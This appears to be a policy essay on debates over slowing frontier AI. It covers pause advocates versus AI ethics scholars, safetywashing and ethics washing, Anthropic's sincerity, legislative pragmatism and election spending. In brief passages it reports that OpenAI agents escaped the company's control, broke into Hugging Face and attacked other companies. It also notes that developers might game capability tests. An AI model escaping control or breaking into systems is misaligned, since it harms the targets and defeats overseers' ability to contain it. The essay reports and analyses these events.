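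Mowshowitz thinks this concession is very damaging. In his view, by racing towards superintelligence to lead on safety, Anthropic encourages others to compete on both, and he considers even Anthropic's safety standards "woefully inadequate". If he is right, the company is hastening a disaster and spreading practices that won't prevent it.

Rivals who copy Anthropic may reduce the chance of catastrophe, while Anthropic's presence at the frontier may raise it by leaving less time for safety research. Amodei must believe that the first effect is larger and Mowshowitz believes that the second is, but neither has measured them. To take invented figures, if copying cut the chance by a fifth, from 10% to 8%, and the lost research time then raised it by a quarter, the chance would be back at 10%.

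Amodei also admits, in a note to his essay, that the strategy still partly works for a company that isn't in the lead. Mowshowitz takes this as a reason to pursue it from second place. Anthropic would lose some influence over its rivals but would do less to speed them up. Amodei's best answer is that a company in second place would attract fewer of the people whose choices put pressure on the others, though he doesn't say how many fewer. He says Anthropic has often given up revenue or large parts of its lead for its mission.

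### When is safety work a cover?

Adam Scholl proposed the word "safetywashing" in a 2022 post on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk. He modelled it on greenwashing, in which polluters advertise their small environmental projects. His example of greenwashing was an oil company that spent little on a butterfly reserve and millions on television commercials about it.

Developers talk about safety much more than they used to. Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026), in *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, studied 424 articles from OpenAI's website and found that "safe" and "safety" appeared 24 times in 2021 and 687 times in 2024. They discuss the result in connection with ethics washing, an older charge against technology companies. But the count would also rise if OpenAI published more articles or did more safety work, so it can't show that the company was ethics washing.

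A critic who suspects safetywashing has to ask whether the company would have done the work anyway, and this is often hard to know. Training a model to follow instructions makes it easier to control and also easier to sell. If Amodei is right that businesses want controllable models, outsiders will struggle to distinguish much of Anthropic's safety work from ordinary product development. Advocates who argue that safety is good for business have the same difficulty, because their argument is strongest for work that companies would do without persuasion.

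Bensinger makes the more serious accusation that Anthropic lied to the public about its Responsible Scaling Policy being a binding commitment. Anthropic's revisions show that the policy wasn't binding, but they don't establish that the company intended to deceive anyone, which lying would require. Even so, anyone who joined Anthropic because of the promise to pause got less than they had expected, and the company still benefited from hiring them.

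### What would an insincere company refuse to pay?

A company can profit from its reputation whether or not it is sincere. Alberto, who writes the AI newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, replied this way to people who called Amodei's first pacing essay a marketing ploy before the share offering. A chief executive who has to satisfy investors may care about other things too, and Amodei was calling for safety regulation long before he had the power to influence it. Profit is therefore not evidence that a company is sincere or insincere.

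Some acts are better evidence of a developer's sincerity than others. Suppose an observer thinks a developer is equally likely to be sincere about safety or to care only about its image. If 90% of sincere developers and 80% of image-conscious ones would publish a safety report, such a report should raise her estimate that the developer is sincere from 50% to only about 53%. If 60% of sincere developers but only 10% of image-conscious ones would sacrifice a large amount of business, that sacrifice should raise her estimate from 50% to about 86%.

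A useful test of whether a safety measure is sincere is whether the company gave up something that a company concerned only with its image would have kept, and whether outsiders can verify the sacrifice. Without verification, a company can claim a sacrifice it never made. Tech Trenches raised this problem about the six-week training delay that Anthropic announced in November, because nobody outside the company had seen the original date. The test measures only sincerity, and a sincere company can still build something dangerous.

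Anthropic's refusal to relax its limits on military use does well on both questions. The $200 million contract it reportedly risked was about 1% of its $16.3 billion revenue in the first half of 2026, and a company might give up that much for good publicity. But the government also banned Anthropic from the Pentagon and labelled it a supply-chain risk, and the company couldn't have known in advance how severe the punishment would be. Outsiders could verify the penalties because a hostile government imposed them in public. According to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026), a court ruled on 27 August that the label was unlawful retaliation, although the litigation was ongoing in October. The refusal is good evidence that Anthropic will give up business rather than allow military uses it objects to. It is weaker evidence that the company would slow down, since Anthropic dropped its promise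 to pause alone in the same month as the ban.

Anthropic's decision to hold back its Claude Mythos model from general release is a less clear case. A sceptic can call it publicity, because a model too dangerous to sell is a strong advertisement for its developer's abilities. The main evidence against this is the length of the delay, since a few weeks could have brought most of the same attention. Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had held the model back from February to June and had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", as Tech Trenches reported. Models less than six months old brought in more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in a recent quarter, according to Yeni Şafak, so four months is a long time to keep the best one from most customers.

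Outsiders could confirm that the public couldn't buy Mythos, but little else. They had to take Anthropic's word for how large its lead was and how much of it the company gave up. They also couldn't rule out a more ordinary reason for waiting, such as having too little computing power to offer the model widely. Anthropic probably did make a real sacrifice by holding Mythos back, but the estimate of its size comes from the person who had the most to gain from a high estimate.

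## How does the objection of AI ethics scholars differ from that of pause advocates?

Many AI ethics scholars object to a private company having as much power as Anthropic had over Mythos. The company decided on its own to build the model, chose who could use it and kept the income. Proof that it was entirely sincere when it held the model back would therefore not satisfy them.

Both groups object to justifying safety measures by their benefits to growth. Pause advocates say this argument understates a danger to everyone. Ethics scholars more often say that it doesn't address who owns AI, who profits from it and whom it harms now.

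Pause advocates object mainly to building AI that nobody can control, while ethics scholars object mainly to how developers treat people and how much power they hold. If a private monopoly could prove that its models would never escape its control, a pause advocate might let it carry on, but an ethics scholar would still object to one company holding so much power over other people's work and data. If a public laboratory paid everyone whose writing it used and let its workers elect their managers, it would answer many of the ethics scholar's complaints. But if it were trying to build a superintelligence that nobody knew how to control, those arrangements wouldn't address any of the pause advocate's concerns.

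Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, attribute the disagreement partly to how likely each group thinks a loss of control is. People who fear losing control of AI think that developers will eventually build agents nobody can control, while ethics scholars tend to think the chance is negligible for the foreseeable future. The two groups also differ in their values. The first group leans towards utilitarianism, which counts everyone's interests equally, including those of future generations. Ethics scholars give priority to the people who already carry the heaviest burdens.

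That priority changes how much growth is worth. Suppose an AI system raises its owners' incomes by 130 units and cuts workers' incomes by 30. The economy grows by 100 units, which someone who accepts the growth premise would count as the loss from delaying the system. But if a unit lost by a worker matters five times as much as a unit gained by an owner, the system does 130 units of good and 150 of harm, so delaying it causes no net loss. An ethics scholar can therefore oppose the system without expecting a catastrophe. She might also drop her objection if the owners compensated the workers, which would not address a pause advocate's objection.

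### Ethics washing

Ethics washing means using talk of ethics to protect a company's reputation without letting ethics restrict what the company does. Ben Wagner, who studies technology policy, used the term in the title of a 2018 essay about ethics as an escape from regulation. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger later applied it to a European Commission expert group on which he had served. He had helped to draft "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow, and he complained in *Ethics Washing Made in Europe* (2019) that the group dropped the phrase because its industry members insisted.

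Scholars soon developed a fuller argument, which starts inside the companies and doesn't require anyone to be lying. In *Owning Ethics* (2019), Jacob Metcalf, Emanuel Moss and danah boyd studied "ethics owners", the employees responsible for ethics at technology companies. According to Wilfley and colleagues' summary of this line of research, ethics owners turn responsibility into process management rather than a moral limit on what the company may do.

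Critics then help to improve the process by proposing bias audits, standard documents describing each model, incident logs and review boards, some of which companies adopt. By this stage everyone is discussing how to build the system well, and no longer whether to build it. In *Better, Nicer, Clearer, Fairer* (2019), Daniel Greene, Anna Lauren Hoffmann and Luke Stark found that the public values statements they examined treated building the technology better as the only ethical way forward.

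This could happen with facial recognition in classrooms, which some parents' groups have fought. A supplier might promise fairness and test its software on children of different races. Critics find that it makes more mistakes with Black children, and the supplier fixes this. The software now identifies all children equally well, but that doesn't help parents who didn't want a school to track their children.

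Elmore and the ethics scholars make almost the same complaint about testing frontier models, but they fear different things and could support the same ban for incompatible reasons.

Improving a process doesn't always keep people from asking whether to stop it, however. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published an audit in 2018 showing that commercial face-analysis software made far more errors on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. In June 2020 IBM stopped selling general-purpose facial recognition and Amazon suspended police use of its version. The protests over the murder of George Floyd probably did more than any audit to cause these decisions, but campaigners could use the audits to argue for stopping. An audit can become an argument for abandoning a product when the auditor is independent and someone has the power to act on the result.

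The legal scholar Elettra Bietti warned in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing* (2020) that when companies use ethics as a cover, critics may make the opposite mistake and dismiss moral philosophy itself. Those critics need moral reasoning to explain what is wrong with the companies' conduct.

### What does OpenAI mean by safety?

Wilfley and colleagues were mainly interested in OpenAI's use of the word "ethics", though they also counted its uses of "safety". They collected web articles and research publications that OpenAI issued between December 2015 and July 2025, counted 75 groups of related terms, and then read the passages that mentioned ethics.

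Only 16 of the 424 web articles used the word "ethics" or a variant of it, and 11 of those used it once. The article that used it most announced a new compliance officer, and used it only to describe his previous job at Uber. OpenAI had tagged 52 research articles "Ethics & Safety", but just seven mentioned ethics in the text. The word was more common in research publications, appearing in 31 of 180. Two of the three papers that used it most had outside co-authors.

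The meaning of safety changed too. Early articles referred to a "concrete safety problem", while later ones often mentioned safety incidents, committees and testing. Wilfley and colleagues conclude that OpenAI absorbed ethics into safety, which favours technical and compliance staff over affected communities and social scientists. This conclusion is close to the first step of the ethics-washing argument.

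The researchers also conclude that OpenAI engaged in significant ethics washing, but their evidence supports this less well. OpenAI hardly uses the word "ethics", which makes it an odd example of a company using talk of ethics as cover. It could also discuss privacy or bias without using the word, and the study measured what the company wrote rather than what it did. The researchers knew that word counts can easily mislead. They found 143 uses of "policy" in 2017 because AI researchers use the word for the rule by which an agent chooses its actions.

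Pérez-Urbina (2025), in *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine*, looked for a similar pattern in 14 texts by AI executives published between 2017 and 2025. He found that the executives commonly acknowledged a risk as a preamble to proposing more technology. Many pro-innovation arguments for safety also start with the danger and then present safer AI as the answer. But he found a broad range of views among the executives, so the pattern doesn't show that everyone who mentions a risk does so to sell technology.

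### Who gains from an AI boom?

The AI Now Institute, a policy research organisation, makes the argument about ownership most fully. Its staff want to turn the industry away from the concentration of power and from what Finn (2025), in *Public Policymaking on AI*, called "unbridled commercial surveillance". *Artificial Power* (Brennan, Kak and Myers West, 2025), the institute's main report that year, argues that people should worry less about whether ChatGPT is useful and more about whether OpenAI's unaccountable power is good for society.

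AI ethics scholars see promises of a transformed future as a way to get public money and energy for AI companies. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, argued for more data centres partly because he thought advanced AI had the best chance of solving climate change. Brennan and colleagues reply that this argument hides the political work a solution needs, such as international cooperation and help for displaced people. They make a similar complaint about the "abundance agenda", a programme of cutting regulation to help governments and companies build more housing and energy infrastructure. They say AI companies can use it to justify claiming scarce electricity.

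This criticism applies to advocates who defend safety as protection for an abundant future. A legislator who accepts that AI will bring abundance as long as it is safe may approve a subsidy for data centres along with a testing law. Brennan and colleagues even cite Klein's interview with Buchanan, the source of the railway argument, as an example of how talk about advanced AI makes dismantling and rebuilding government seem inevitable.

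AI Now does make some pro-innovation arguments. In the same report, it complains that the industry has presented regulation as opposed to innovation and ignored "the role regulation plays in enhancing innovation and competition". Buchanan could have written that, but AI Now has in mind competition against the largest AI companies, while Buchanan was explaining how those companies could move faster.

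By 2026 the institute was also making its case on frontier safety. In September its senior research scientist, Boyan Milanov, said that letting the industry regulate itself would "never be reliable enough to replace proper safety", according to the AI Now Institute. Heidy Khlaaf, its chief AI scientist, said companies have a conflict of interest when they report the risks of their own products. Most pause advocates would agree with both.

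### The 2023 pause letter

Some ethics scholars think pause advocates accept the AI industry's description of its product, even though they reject its plans. The first clear example of this objection followed a March 2023 open letter from the Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark co-founded. The letter, quoted in Daily Nous' *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems* (2023), asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It called on the laboratories and independent experts to use the time to write shared safety protocols, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused.

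The letter cited *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper about large language models by Gebru, the linguist Emily Bender and others. Gebru, Bender and their co-authors objected within days in a statement from the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which Gebru had founded after losing her job at Google in a dispute over that paper. They criticized the letter for "fearmongering and AI hype" about imaginary digital minds (DAIR 2023). They said it addressed none of the harms already under way, including the exploitation of workers, the taking of data without consent, the rapid spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few hands.

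DAIR's objection to a pause also concerned what would happen during and after it. DAIR wrote that AI development was not "a preordained path where our only choice is how fast to run". A six-month pause would slow development but leave the same companies to choose its direction afterwards. DAIR wanted regulation to make developers disclose their training data and model designs, and to hold them responsible for what their models produce. It also wanted the people most affected, such as gig workers, artists and immigrants at digitally monitored borders, to have a say.

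Another co-author, Margaret Mitchell, said in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that the letter rested on many questionable assumptions and set priorities that benefited its backers. "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have," she added. Elon Musk gave critics another reason for suspicion when he announced his own AI company four months after signing the letter.

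In *The AI Con* (2025), Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna extended this criticism to everyone who warns of superintelligence. They treat "artificial intelligence" as largely a marketing term for many kinds of automation, and regard people who promise a superhuman machine and people who fear one as holding two versions of the same belief. Brennan and colleagues argue that warnings about all-powerful AI have a Streisand effect, drawing attention to the technology and encouraging people to adopt it. They add that the warnings have narrowed the political debate to whether to go faster or slower. This argument resembles the criti-hype critique, but its targets now include people who want to stop the companies.

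Gebru and Torres also trace much of AI safety to a group of overlapping movements, for which they use the acronym TESCREAL, and trace the movements' ideas about intelligence to eugenics. The group includes transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism, which gives people in the far future the same moral weight as people alive today. Gebru and Torres argue that believing a machine could bring utopia or extinction spurs people to build it before anyone else does.

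This last claim has some historical support, since concern about the dangers of AI helped motivate the founders of both OpenAI and Anthropic. But it doesn't fit pause advocates well, because they want nobody to build the machine. Where an idea came from also doesn't determine whether it is true. Bristow and colleagues note that even critics of TESCREAL are unsure how far AI developers and researchers share its ideas, and suggest separating the general aim of making AI safe from particular views about humanity's destiny.

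### Whose harm counts as a safety problem?

Tegmark has said that once everyone is extinct, "all these other issues cease to even matter". That is true, but it doesn't determine how to divide effort between preventing extinction and reducing other harms. Someone who thinks extinction is very unlikely, or that extra money would do little to prevent it, could accept Tegmark's point and still work on discrimination.

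*Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, November 2026) measured how researchers divide their effort. It used a language model to classify the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics between 2020 and 2025. Safety papers rose from 0.5% of the total to 6.4%, and in 2025 they outnumbered ethics papers for the first time, by 1,282 to 1,213.

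Of the 2,182 safety papers, eight mentioned race and none named Black communities. Only 11% mentioned any harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of ethics papers. The conclusion is that whether people treat a harm as a catastrophe or as mere bias depends on who is harmed rather than how severe it is.

Some of these results follow from the definitions. The classifier put most work on social bias under ethics, and a paper about catastrophic risk didn't count as mentioning harm to people unless it named another harm too. A paper on preventing a pandemic that would kill millions could therefore fall outside the 11%. Silva and Oduro acknowledge the first problem, so they also checked the language of all 254 papers that focused on race, whichever field they belonged to. Only three described racial harm as a safety problem. Several of the others showed that safety measures had caused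 racial harm, for example when filters for toxic language worked badly for speakers of African American English.

The same definitions appear in law. SB 53 counts a risk as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. An algorithm that refers too few Black patients for extra care, as one widely used American system did, could hurt far more than 50 people without causing such an incident. A pause on more capable models wouldn't affect that algorithm.

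The study is some evidence against the common complaint that safety distracts from ethics. At these conferences, the number of ethics papers nearly quadrupled and their share of accepted papers stayed between 5% and 7%, even as safety research grew. The study can't show how much more ethics research there would have been otherwise, and attention from legislators may be scarcer than space at conferences. The study also found just 28 papers on control, deception, dangerous capabilities and biological risk, so if academic research neglects Black communities, it also neglects the pause advocates' main fears. However, 28 is a low estimate because much safety research appears outside these conferences.

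### What did the incidents of 2026 change?

DAIR called the risks in the 2023 letter hypothetical. By September 2026, OpenAI's agents had escaped the company's control several times and broken into Hugging Face, according to WYSO's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026). Independent researchers said OpenAI had known about some of these incidents and kept quiet. Pause advocates can now point to systems that caused damage their developer didn't intend, which makes it much harder to argue that loss of control is only a story that sells AI.

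The incidents are weaker evidence that AI could cause extinction, because an agent can break into a company without being able to defeat humanity. They also support part of the ethics argument. News reports said the agents "went rogue", and DAIR had warned against this kind of language because it makes the software sound responsible. OpenAI built the agents, ran the tests and decided what to disclose. Ethics scholars who blame the company and pause advocates who fear the AI can both conclude that OpenAI should not be the only judge of its own systems.

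Claims that the technology doesn't work have held up less well than claims about power. Brennan and colleagues wrote in June 2025 that no profitable uses of AI existed "or are even on the horizon", and cited a survey in which 76% of AI researchers thought it unlikely that scaling up current methods would produce artificial general intelligence, meaning AI as capable as people across most tasks. A year later, customers were paying Anthropic billions of dollars a quarter, though revenue isn't profit and the surveyed researchers could still prove right. Brennan and colleagues' main argument was that accepting the industry's plans would harm the public "whether or not the technology even works well", so it didn't depend on AI being weak, and more capable AI would give its owners more power.

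### Disagreements among ethics scholars

Scholars and groups who criticise AI on ethical grounds disagree widely about long-term risk. Bender and Hanna reject talk of superintelligence. Khlaaf separates real safety problems from "unsubstantiated extinction claims" and, according to the AI Now Institute, would study the real ones with established methods of risk assessment. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) is closer to the safety side. It says that the organisation takes long-term risks seriously but doesn't want them to crowd out the governance of models already in use.

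In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject both utopian and dystopian accounts of superintelligence. They still think AI is important, and compare it to electricity and the internet. Abeba Birhane and colleagues have also criticised their own field, AI ethics, for relying too much on abstract Western philosophy, which can reduce people's actual suffering to a theoretical puzzle.

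Some people belong to both groups. Laura Weidinger, whose classification of AI harms Silva and Oduro used to define ethics research, signed the 2026 petition asking for the tools to slow frontier AI. Signing did not require her to say that extinction was likely. She wrote in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) that if AI will be as transformative as electricity, a "mindless race" without assurances about governance, safety or the public interest is the wrong way to introduce it.

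### Where could the two groups work together?

Bristow and colleagues found that the two groups already support many of the same policies and that both doubt companies take their responsibilities seriously. Liability is the clearest example of a shared policy. The 2023 pause letter called for liability for harm caused by AI, and DAIR wanted developers to answer for what their products do. Independent inspectors would also serve both groups if they looked for discrimination and stolen data as well as dangerous capabilities.

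The two groups might also agree on who should decide. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), the political theorist Hélène Landemore proposed a citizens' assembly, independent of AI companies and national governments, to set the pace of frontier development. This would meet DAIR's demand that affected people have a say. The assembly could choose a pause, but pause advocates would risk an informed assembly voting to continue.

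AI ethics scholars and pause advocates could unite in opposing new data centres without agreeing on principles. AI Now works with local organisers who want to stop the centres being built, mainly because of the burden on communities and the power the centres give to large companies. Fewer data centres would also serve pause advocates' aims, because developers would have less computing power to train more capable models.

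Competition policy is more likely to divide the two groups. AI Now welcomed the government's antitrust cases against Google and wants to reduce a few companies' control over AI. A pause advocate may prefer a few large developers because they are easier to monitor and coordinate. An ethics scholar might see an agreement among dominant companies to limit what they build as a cartel, even if it made everyone safer.

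## What is the case for meeting policymakers where they are?

Even if ethics scholars and pause advocates agreed on every policy, most bills would still need the support of 60 senators, and many senators care more about growth and American leadership than about extinction or the power of large companies. Pragmatists therefore think advocates should offer senators reasons to support AI safety that they already accept.

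Anton Leicht makes the fullest current version of this case in *The Flood* and other essays on the politics of AI. He argues that a bill can get through a divided government only if the case for safety is "available in all languages". A moderate who likes technology might support a narrow rule for frontier models but refuse to appear beside the usual pro-regulation groups. A left-wing populist might gladly talk about the risks but want nothing to do with people with ties to AI companies.

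### A modest law now or a strong law never

Pragmatists say a modest law that takes effect protects people better than a strong bill that fails. Leicht applied this reasoning to the Great American AI Act, the June 2026 draft that became the FRONTIER Act. The draft would have turned the strictest state laws on frontier AI into federal law, made them easier to enforce, and funded the federal centre that tests models. In exchange, the industry would have got preemption.

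Leicht thought the draft's safety gains were real. Americans for Responsible Innovation responded to the draft with an advertising campaign against Trahan, one of its two sponsors. According to Leicht, the adverts left out what the draft would do for safety, and one ended with images of a candlelight vigil for dead children. He worries that politicians who care about safety but disagree with its usual advocates on other matters will now keep quiet.

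The groups that rejected the draft believed that state laws and growing public concern would bring a better offer. Events partly support them. The July bill preempted fewer kinds of state law, though without a time limit, and Leicht concedes that the June version would probably have failed anyway.

Whether an advocate should back a modest law depends on how it would affect the chances of a stronger one. Suppose a modest law offers 30 units of protection and has a 60% chance of passing, while a strong law offers 100 units and has a 15% chance. The modest law is worth 18 units on average and the strong one 15, so she should back the modest one. But suppose passing it would rule out the strong law, and another year of public concern would raise the strong law's chances to 25%. Waiting is then worth 25 units on average, so she should wait unless a year without any law would lose more than seven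 units of protection.

Leicht also tells accelerationists to accept regulation soon. In *Failing the Future* (April 2026), he argues that an industry that denies the need for rules can't help write them. Meanwhile, he says, harmful uses of AI will make the public angrier, and moderates will enter the 2028 presidential primaries with no record to defend against populists. He expects a bill able to protect those moderates would need at least outside oversight of developers and help for workers. Leicht is making a pro-innovation argument for safety, and he is asking for more regulation than most accelerationists want.

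### Small laws as foundations

A modest law can also prepare the way for a stricter one. Leicht, in *Press Play To Continue* (March 2026), proposed a plan with three steps:

- Legislators require transparency, safety reporting and protection for whistleblowers, and governments hire people who can understand what the companies report.
- Independent assessors check whether developers keep their promises, under close supervision.
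- Legislators write narrow rules to fix the failures that the assessors find.

The order reflects how little anyone knows about which rules will work. In an earlier essay, *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (2025), Leicht pointed out that a campaign for a pause at the level of GPT-4, or for a fixed limit on training computation, would already have become unworkable. Well-informed officials can revise a rule more easily than a movement can change what it campaigns for.

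Critics of gradual regulation can reply that Leicht's plan may take too long. He thought it could work within "months to years", but if each step took two years, the first narrow safety rules would arrive after about six, and recursive self-improvement could have produced several generations of models by then. The evidence that justifies a rule might also come from a disaster that the rule should have prevented.

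Pause advocates still have a reason to want the first two steps, because a government can't enforce a pause without people who know how to find large training runs and test models. The dispute is about whether to ask for a pause while the government builds those offices or only afterwards.

### Does sounding hostile to technology cost access?

Leicht thought AI safety had two political assets in 2025, genuine public support and credible experts, and he feared that a popular movement would damage both. Trump administration officials were already watching who funded safety groups and readily dismissed advice they could trace to major donors. The 99 senators who voted that summer to remove a proposed ban on state AI laws believed the public opposition to it was genuine. Leicht thinks a funded protest campaign would have made that opposition easier to dismiss.

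He accepts that radical groups can help moderates, as some research on environmental protest suggests, but only if people see the two as clearly separate. Safety organisations and protest groups often share donors, so an opponent could easily link them.

A test came in March 2026, when Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill to halt the construction of data centres. Leicht reported that moderate Democrats, including Senators Mark Warner and John Fetterman, attacked the idea within hours, using labels such as "idiocy" and "China First". He concluded that the radicals had no friendly moderates to help.

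But he also predicted that legislators would condemn the moratorium to show that their own AI proposals weren't hostile to growth. If those proposals include safety rules, the moratorium will have had a positive radical flank effect by making them look moderate.

Gabriel Alfour designed a campaign for ControlAI, a group that works to prevent superintelligence. In *The Spectre haunting the "AI Safety" Community* (2026), he argues that most policymakers have never heard of the risk of extinction, so advocates should tell them about it and worry less about respectability or the Overton window. Blunt advocates do get some meetings. Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote a book arguing that superintelligent AI would kill everyone, met Sanders in February 2026, a month before he introduced his bill. But Sanders was already a critic of large companies, so we can't infer much from the meeting about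 how a moderate Republican would react.

### Leading the Future and the Bores campaign

Politicians also worry about campaign money. Leading the Future is a super PAC, a group that can spend unlimited sums on elections if it works independently of candidates. Its donors include Andreessen, his fellow venture capitalist Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It opposes a patchwork of state AI laws and told Fox News that it supports "pro-innovation candidates" who want a national framework (*AI-backed super PAC expands into multiple GOP primaries after claiming early wins*).

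Its first major target was Bores, who sponsored New York's RAISE Act and was running for Congress in Manhattan. Leicht thinks the group wanted to copy Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that had defeated a few critics and frightened the rest of Congress. In April he called the choice of Bores a mistake. Bores was likeable and his law was moderate, and the attacks brought him publicity and donations. Leicht also warned that Bores "might well lose".

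Bores lost the Democratic primary on 23 June to Micah Lasher, who led by 39% to 35% with 85% of the vote counted, according to the Washington Examiner's *Micah Lasher wins Democratic primary to succeed Jerry Nadler* (2026). Leading the Future spent $8 million opposing Bores, and Public First, a rival network that Anthropic helped fund, spent $15 million supporting him, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

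Bores therefore lost with more AI money behind him than against him. Lasher was the chosen successor of the retiring congressman, Jerry Nadler, and had the support of former mayor Michael Bloomberg, according to City & State's *Micah takes Manhattan* (2026). A four-point loss in such a race is poor evidence that voters punish politicians for regulating AI.

Leicht thought neither side had a convincing account of the result. He was more concerned that AI money turns any race it enters into a fight about AI, which has led congressional leaders to advise members to avoid the subject. He proposes creating many safety groups with different politics, so that opponents can't raise money against a single enemy. Although he opposes a pause, he would include groups that want one if their donors believe in it.

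The November midterms gave politicians less reason to be afraid. Of Leading the Future's 48 candidates, 41 won, with two races still uncalled, but NDTV Profit noted that many had run in safe seats. Most of the group's candidates in competitive races lost, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'*. Ten of Public First's 17 candidates won, including Scott Wiener, the author of California's AI safety bills. Democrats did well across the country for many reasons, so these figures can't isolate the effect of AI. But Wiener's win shows that a politician can write a strict AI bill, face a rich industry and still reach Congress.

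### Could a badly designed pause do harm?

Some pragmatists would like a pause but fear the version politicians would pass. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, took this position in 2023. He wrote that the world would pause immediately if the decision were his. He also disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and, through her, had a financial interest in Anthropic and OpenAI.

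Karnofsky worried that a campaign for a full pause might produce a partial one. If only some countries paused, researchers could move to the others. A law full of loopholes might stop only the careful developers. If a law banned large training runs but allowed work on chips, algorithms and improvements to finished models, progress might resume very quickly when the ban ended. To use invented figures, if better chips and algorithms tripled what a developer could do with the same money each year, the first training run after a two-year ban could be nine times as powerful as the last one before it.

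He didn't reject every partial pause. He thought, with low confidence, that an American moratorium on larger training runs would probably be good if the public broadly supported it, even before other countries joined. But he thought a pause by executive order would be bad if enforcement was patchy and the next president was likely to cancel it.

Other safety researchers argued that year for a conditional pause instead of an unconditional one, which would immediately stop developers from building, for instance, anything more powerful than GPT-4. Under a conditional pause, developers would stop when tests showed that a model had a dangerous ability, such as copying itself and surviving without human help, and would continue only after showing they could control the danger.

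A conditional pause would let researchers study more capable models before the pause began. It might also last longer, because clear evidence of danger would make the public more willing to wait. It was easier to support in 2023, since companies did not have to stop anything they were already doing. But companies might game the tests, the public might find the policy harder to understand, and testers might notice the danger too late.

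Three years ago, Karnofsky hoped that company policies would create wide agreement on conditional pausing and that government rules would follow. Anthropic has since weakened its own promise to pause, which shows how little a voluntary condition can achieve when rivals don't share it. AI agents have also escaped from test environments and attacked other companies, so a reasonable condition for pausing might already be met. If so, a conditional pause would now require developers to stop work they are already doing, and it would lose much of its political advantage. But the public is now much closer to the broad concern that Karnofsky wanted behind an American moratorium.

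Leicht still thinks a partial pause would be worse than none. If America paused alone, chips, money and researchers would move elsewhere, perhaps to places with governments that voters can't influence. A treaty could prevent this, but negotiating one would take years, and politicians facing an election would want to pass the domestic part first and claim a victory. He also likes that several private companies now compete at the frontier and that democracies control most of the supply chain.

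Pause advocates can answer that this is an objection to a bad pause, and that most of them want the treaty too. How much risk of a bad pause they should accept depends on how dangerous the present path is:

| Chance of catastrophe (invented figures) | Present path | After a good pause | After a bad pause | A pause is worth trying if the chance of a good one is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone fairly hopeful | 10% | 5% | 15% | 50% |
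| Someone very worried | 50% | 20% | 55% | 14% |

Leicht acknowledges that people who think doom is likely will accept almost any progress, however unreliable. He and a pause advocate could therefore agree about how Congress behaves and still disagree about whether to campaign for a pause.

### What if the advocates mean it?

Many people who say that safety serves innovation do want both. Karnofsky began from a strong presumption that scientific progress is good and treated AI as an exception. Mowshowitz writes in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that nearly all the employees and researchers who signed the 2026 petition want better medicine, science and chatbots, and that most want AI to advance at least as fast as the petition's opponents do. He says they object to an extremely fast rise to superintelligence. Someone who holds these views concedes nothing by telling a senator that she supports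 innovation.

This is a better defense of her honesty than of her strategy. She may believe both the growth premise and the exception, but a senator who hears only about innovation may remember the premise and forget the exception. She can reduce this risk by stating the exception every time.

Sincere advocates also have trouble proving their sincerity. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* (2026) cites a survey of AI safety experts from two years earlier, in which Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, said outsiders find it hard to trust the field's stated motives when they "lead to the same outcomes as deliberate power-seeking". Daniel Filan, another researcher, compared AI developers with oil companies founded by people worried about climate change. Voters who hear a developer's employees praise innovation have reason to ask whose interests those employees serve.

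### Does AI safety need more supporters or quieter ones?

Transformer, a publication about AI policy, argues that years of private meetings between experts and officials have failed, and that lobbyists and populists filled the space that safety advocates left. It proposes a broad coalition of people worried about jobs, children, surveillance and data centres. Alex McCoy, who organises on the left for the advocacy group Humans First, told Transformer that Congress will act on AI and that organised constituencies will decide how. Existential risk came last among the public's AI concerns in a 2025 poll, so safety advocates may need to ally with more popular causes to get it onto the agenda at all.

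Leicht draws the opposite conclusion from the same weakness. Because more people worry about jobs and technology companies than about AI safety, he expects the lobbies for those concerns to win whenever the coalition has to choose. Safety advocates might get a pause on data centres without the chip export controls they think such a pause needs. A broad coalition did defeat the ban on state AI laws, but its members only had to agree on what they opposed.

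In *Seductive Salience* (April 2026), he therefore recommends keeping frontier safety out of public argument for as long as possible, because frontier safety needs precise rules, which are hard to write when public attention is high. He admits that this delays the public's say, but argues that elected representatives may try to solve a problem first and let voters judge the result.

The coalition has its own difficulties. A protest outside Anthropic's office in March 2026 drew at most a couple of hundred people. John Sherman wants campaigners to recruit anxious parents and opponents of data centres. He lost a job at the Center for AI Safety after clips emerged of him saying that the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the labs. He said he regretted the language. *Transformer* argues, however, that political organising gives angry people a better outlet than violence.

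Leicht's advice to keep frontier safety quiet has become much harder to follow. In November's exit polls, 56% of voters called AI and data centres crucial or a major factor in their decision, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation. For issues that can't stay quiet, Leicht recommends preparing good policies before politicians need them, and this advice now looks more useful. It is also compatible with McCoy's coalition, which could push for rules that specialists had already written.

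### When should advocates take the modest deal?

The pragmatic case is strongest when advocates have little time and few allies, when an official is ready to act, and when legislators can tighten the measure later.

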